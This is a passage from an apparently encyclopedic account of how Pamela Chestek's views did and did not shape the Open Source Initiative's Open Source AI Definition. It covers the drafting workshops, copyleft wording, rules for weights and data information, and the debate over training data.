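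Towards the end of the panel, Chestek wondered whether the problem might fade as the technology matured, just as she thought early fears about the telephone and the car had faded. She said she knew less about this than anyone else on the panel. Jalali was less hopeful, because governments can control physical goods much more easily than files on the internet, and users had already removed the safety filters from openly released image models. Lee said solutions might come with time, but that powerful people shape how a technology is used. She gave the example of the lantern laws, which made even candles a means of watching Black and Indigenous people.

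## 2023 onward: what reached OSI's definition of open-source AI

OSI credits Chestek with one change to its Open Source AI Definition. Other parts of the definition resemble things she said in 2022, but many people were saying the same things, and OSI rarely recorded who had persuaded whom. OSI's account of the whole process lists her among the experts in the 2022 round but doesn't link any idea to her.

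### The February 2023 report

OSI published a 20-page report on the 2022 round in February 2023, according to Datanami. The report quoted Chestek asking whether having no copyright might be a great outcome, to support wider access to training data.

In the interview, Chestek's question was about "these works", meaning models and other things that machines make. Maffulli had asked about models such as the one a spam filter produces, and had remarked that if copyright doesn't cover something, it may be hard to tell whether it is open source. According to the Open Source Initiative's transcript, Chestek turned to permission for training data only later, when she said "I can't get past the dataset" and stressed that copyright does cover much of it.

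Even if nobody owns a model's weights, the photographers whose pictures trained it keep their rights, so an argument for wider access to data needs another basis, such as fair use. Elsewhere in the interview, Chestek asked whether people would build better models by using more data instead of restricting it, which is closer to OSI's point and would have suited the report better. The quotation OSI used shows that it drew on her interview, but it is weak evidence that her view of models influenced the definition.

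### The first drafting meetings

The first drafting meeting took place on 21 June 2023 at Mozilla's headquarters in San Francisco and lasted four hours. OSI's recap lists Maffulli, three OSI directors (Chestek, Aeva Black and Justin Colannino) and eight outside participants, including the open-source lawyers Heather Meeker and Luis Villa.

Several people sympathised with the aims of "responsible" licences, but the consensus was that licences are the wrong way to enforce ethical limits. One participant complained that the licence for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, banned medical uses. Researchers hoping to help people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, therefore couldn't use it, and they didn't have the millions of dollars needed to train their own model.

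Chestek had opposed use restrictions at the October panel, so the outcome matched her view. But OSI had applied the same rule to software for 25 years, and a meeting of mostly open-source specialists would probably have kept it without her.

OSI also defended the rule to a less sympathetic audience at a workshop in Addis Ababa that November. Members of the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which promotes open technology for development, proposed adding a "do no harm" principle and allowing people to share systems only for responsible purposes. OSI answered that ethical questions depend on context and belong in a project's governance and policies. It added that neither a definition nor Meta or Alphabet should dictate acceptable use, according to the Open Source Initiative's *DPGA members engage in Open Source AI Definition workshop*. Chestek had made much the same point using Oracle as an example,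 though OSI did not mention her.

The San Francisco group was divided over training data, and OSI made data the main question at its next workshop, in Portland in July. Participants discussed software, weights and data separately. According to OSI's account, they readily agreed that all software "written by a human and copyrightable" must be open source. This wording is the closest match to Chestek's copyright argument in the 2023 record. But human authorship is a basic rule of US copyright law, so any copyright lawyer could have suggested it.

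OSI proposed terms that would let anyone use, retrain and redistribute model weights. The group was less sure about this but thought it could reach agreement. Some AI developers said they could modify a model without its original dataset if they had a precise description of it. Others saw the data as the model's source code and the weights as the finished program.

### Licensing in the webinars

Other lawyers also discussed Chestek's subject in the autumn webinars. McCoy Smith of Lex Pan Law asked whether copyright could keep AI open. According to *Copyright*, the Open Source Initiative's summary of his talk, he suggested that legislation, contracts or public pledges might be needed instead.

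Chestek had raised the same doubt but was less worried about it, because weights without copyright might already be free. Smith wanted to replace copyright licences, but none of his options is an easy substitute for copyleft. A new law could bind everyone but might take years to pass, and a contract binds only those who agree to it. A developer can also publicly pledge not to enforce its rights, but while the pledge reassures users, it can't make them share their improvements.

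Mary Hardy, a lawyer at Microsoft, examined whether existing software licences suit model weights. One problem is that the GPL defines source code as the preferred form for making changes. For a model, that could mean the weights, which developers often adjust directly, or the data and code needed to rebuild them. A company selling a modified model under the GPL could not be sure whether it had to release its dataset. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Should we use open source licenses for ML/AI models?*, Hardy doubted that new, highly specific licences would help, because they might be incompatible with one another.

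Chestek's advice to apply a licence when the law is unclear doesn't solve this problem. It works best with permissive licences such as MIT, which impose few conditions on users. With a copyleft licence, users need to know exactly what they must pass on.

Ivo Emanuilov and Jutta Suksi argued that a trained model is not really a computer program and does not fit most open-source software licences. They wanted a definition to focus on the "recipe" for making a model, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Deep Dive* (2023). By the end of the webinars, OSI had heard doubts about licensing models from several people besides Chestek.

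All Things Open listed only a title and time for her own session that October, "Open Source 201", and it may not have dealt with AI. In 2025 she gave a talk at the same conference called "Licensing 201", which *State of the Source at ATO 2025* describes as an advanced primer on open-source licences. The earlier session may have covered similar material, but the only evidence is the similar title.

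### The edit to draft 0.0.3

OSI's draft 0.0.2 included the freedom to use an AI system "for any purpose without any limitations" and the freedom to share it on the same basis. Draft 0.0.3 kept "for any purpose" but dropped "without any limitations". OSI's *Closing the 2023 rounds of Deep Dive AI with first draft piece* (2023) says that the change was "recommended by Chestek" and that a question about copyleft also came up at a workshop in Monterey.

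The old wording in draft 0.0.2 conflicted with copyleft. A university might release a model on condition that anyone who distributes a modified version does so on the same terms. A company that improves the model could then sell it to anyone for any purpose, but couldn't forbid its customers to copy it. Read literally, the draft would have rejected the university's terms because that condition limits sharing, although OSI has long approved copyleft licences for software.

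The new draft kept "for any purpose", so it allowed copyleft but not use restrictions. The university can decide what terms the company passes on, but it can't prohibit the company from selling to an army or a casino. A RAIL licence would still not meet the definition because it forbids particular uses.

OSI did not say why Chestek recommended the change. The reason was probably copyleft, because OSI mentioned it in the same sentence and she knew the subject well. Copyleft could also explain why the phrase disappeared from the freedom to use. Some copyleft licences, such as the Affero GPL, require anyone who modifies a program and runs it as an online service to offer users its source code, which arguably limits use as well as sharing.

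This is the best evidence that Chestek influenced the definition. OSI named her, the wording changed as she had recommended, and the deleted phrase never returned. Version 1.0 went further and stated that licence terms may require people to release modified versions under the original terms. Nothing shows who proposed that sentence.

Chestek may have influenced the four freedoms in other ways. OSI developed the wording of the freedoms at workshops in Monterey, Raleigh and Addis Ababa, where it did not ask participants to make their names public. OSI has since called this an omission in transparency, which it corrected in later stages.

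### Code and weights in version 1.0

OSI released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024. It has separate rules for code, weights and information about training data, and a system must satisfy all of them. Someone who publishes only a model's weights can't call them "open source weights", even under the MIT licence, because the code and data information are missing.

OSI's definition requires developers to release the complete source code used to train and run the system under OSI-approved licences. This is consistent with Chestek's view that copyright clearly covers code written by people, but nobody in the series had disputed that.

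The Open Source Initiative (OSI) requires only that weights carry OSI-approved "terms", not that developers use any specific legal mechanism. OSI says that weights "may be free by their nature" or may need a licence, and the FAQ in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* explains that OSI takes no position on whether copyright covers them. Developers therefore don't have to use a conventional copyright licence, but they must state explicitly that the weights are freely available to everyone.

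This rule is close to what Chestek said in 2022. It is compatible with her view that weights probably have no copyright, and it gives users the written assurance she thought a licence provided. It also reduces the drawback she saw in licensing everything, because a developer can promise that the weights are free without claiming to own them.

The resemblance doesn't prove that the rule came from Chestek, because others made similar points during the drafting. Besides the webinar speakers, a contributor to OSI's forum thread on *Draft v.0.0.7* argued that copyright licences on published models would be unenforceable, so developers couldn't enforce copyleft or demand credit. The contributor suggested contracts as a workaround.

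That comment also shows a limit to the change Chestek recommended. The definition allows developers to put copyleft terms on weights, but it can't make those terms enforceable.

The rules also affected Danish Contractor's side of the October debate. BLOOM, one of the models he had mentioned, has a RAIL licence, and OSI's volunteers concluded that it would probably pass if its developers changed their terms. Five systems passed, including Pythia from the research group EleutherAI and OLMo from the research institute AI2, while Meta's Llama 2 and xAI's Grok did not. OSI said these results were not certifications.

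### The dispute over training data

Version 1.0 requires developers to provide enough "data information" for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but they do not have to publish all their training data. This information includes a full description of the data, how the developer obtained and processed it, and where others can get any data that is public or for sale.

OSI's FAQ divides training data into four classes. Developers must share open data, say where to find public data and data that others can obtain or buy, and describe in detail any data they cannot share, such as medical records. This fits Chestek's remark that no single answer would suit every dataset. Her example of weather readings might count as open data, while a collection of copyrighted photographs might be available only from the photographers.

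The FAQ appears stricter than the definition. It includes all legally shareable data in what people need to modify a system, whereas the definition calls for descriptions and lists. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) read the definition as not requiring developers to provide training data. The FAQ suggests that a company must release a dataset it owns and could lawfully publish, even if it prefers to keep the data private, but the definition does not clearly require this.

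There is no sign that Chestek shaped the data rule. It grew out of a vote in early 2024, when OSI asked four groups of volunteers, each examining one AI system, which parts people need in order to use, study, modify and share it. The combined votes classed training code as required but training datasets only as "maybe required". OSI says it drew the line between "likely" and "maybe" required arbitrarily, to test whether a definition that didn't require the data would still exclude systems such as Llama. OSI published the volunteers' names, which include Contractor's but not Chestek's.

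Critics objected that nobody can fully modify a model without its data. A contributor to the forum thread on *Draft v.0.0.9* compared a model with PostgreSQL, a database program. If every running copy of PostgreSQL disappeared, people could rebuild it from the source code, but they would need both the code and the data to rebuild a model's weights. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, called the result "less than Open Source", according to The New Stack's *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (2024).

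OSI gave a partly technical reply in its FAQ, arguing that AI developers don't necessarily use the original data when they modify a trained model, since they can train the existing weights further.

Maffulli replied in All Things Open's *For the good of us all* that European law lets developers train on some copyrighted works but not redistribute them, so requiring developers to publish all their training data could force them to break the law. He said the requirement would also exclude models trained on private medical data and leave open-source developers with smaller datasets than their competitors.

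This explains why some developers have to withhold data, but it doesn't show that users can manage without it. Suppose a hospital trains a model on scans and later finds that 500 of them had the wrong diagnosis. Outsiders could train the model further on correct scans, which might reduce the errors, but only the hospital could remove the 500 scans and retrain the model from scratch. Outsiders therefore wouldn't have the same ability to modify the system as its original developers, which OSI's FAQ says open source should give everyone.

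But under the critics' rule, the hospital's model could never be open source, however much else the hospital published. They can reasonably answer that a useful model doesn't have to qualify as open source. OSI wanted a definition that could cover medical AI, so it accepted less freedom to modify such systems.

One of Chestek's concerns in 2022 was that she didn't know where the large photo collections came from. Data information would let users of a system that meets the definition find out. They would still not know whether the developer's lack of permission had tainted the model, because describing a dataset does not clear the rights in it.

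### Chestek's defence and the definition since

The day after the release, Chestek and other directors answered questions at All Things Open in Raleigh. She said that "nobody disagrees about the principles," only about the implementation (Brockmeier, 2024, *OSI board AMA at All Things Open*). She called the implementation "the piece of it that we know is going to change" and hoped that people would agree once the industry was more stable.

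Her claim about the principles was too strong. Supporters of RAIL licences reject the freedom to use a system for any purpose, and so did some of the participants in Addis Ababa. Her claim better describes the dispute over data, in which both sides wanted people to be able to study and modify AI systems but disagreed about what that required.

She was firmer about use restrictions. If a system's licence limits commercial use, she said, "that's just not open source", and there is no need to check what its developer disclosed about the data. She had taken the same position in 2022. It made many cases easy to decide but did not settle the argument over data.

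The definition has no legal force, and OSI depends on others to accept it. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software projects, called the definition's publication premature and noted that OSI has no trademark it could use to stop Meta from calling Llama open source. Open Future was more favourable in *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024). It valued the definition's clear stance on which systems do not qualify, but considered the data requirements unsettled. Version 1.0 was still current when OSI briefed its affiliates in 2025. The slides, published as *2025 affiliates town hall* (2025), quoted Meta's comment that "there is no single open source AI definition".

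The legal problem behind the data rule remained in 2026. A study that year for COMMUNIA, which campaigns for the public domain, found that copyright restrictions and legal uncertainty were holding back European developers of open-source AI. The finding supports Maffulli's legal argument, although one of the researchers, Alek Tarkowski, had worked with OSI on its data policy. In *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union*, Tarkowski and Drabczyk recommended that the law let research institutions share and republish curated training datasets. If the EU made this change, copyright would no longer be a good reason for those institutions to withhold such data, but privacy law could still prevent a hospital from publishing its scans.
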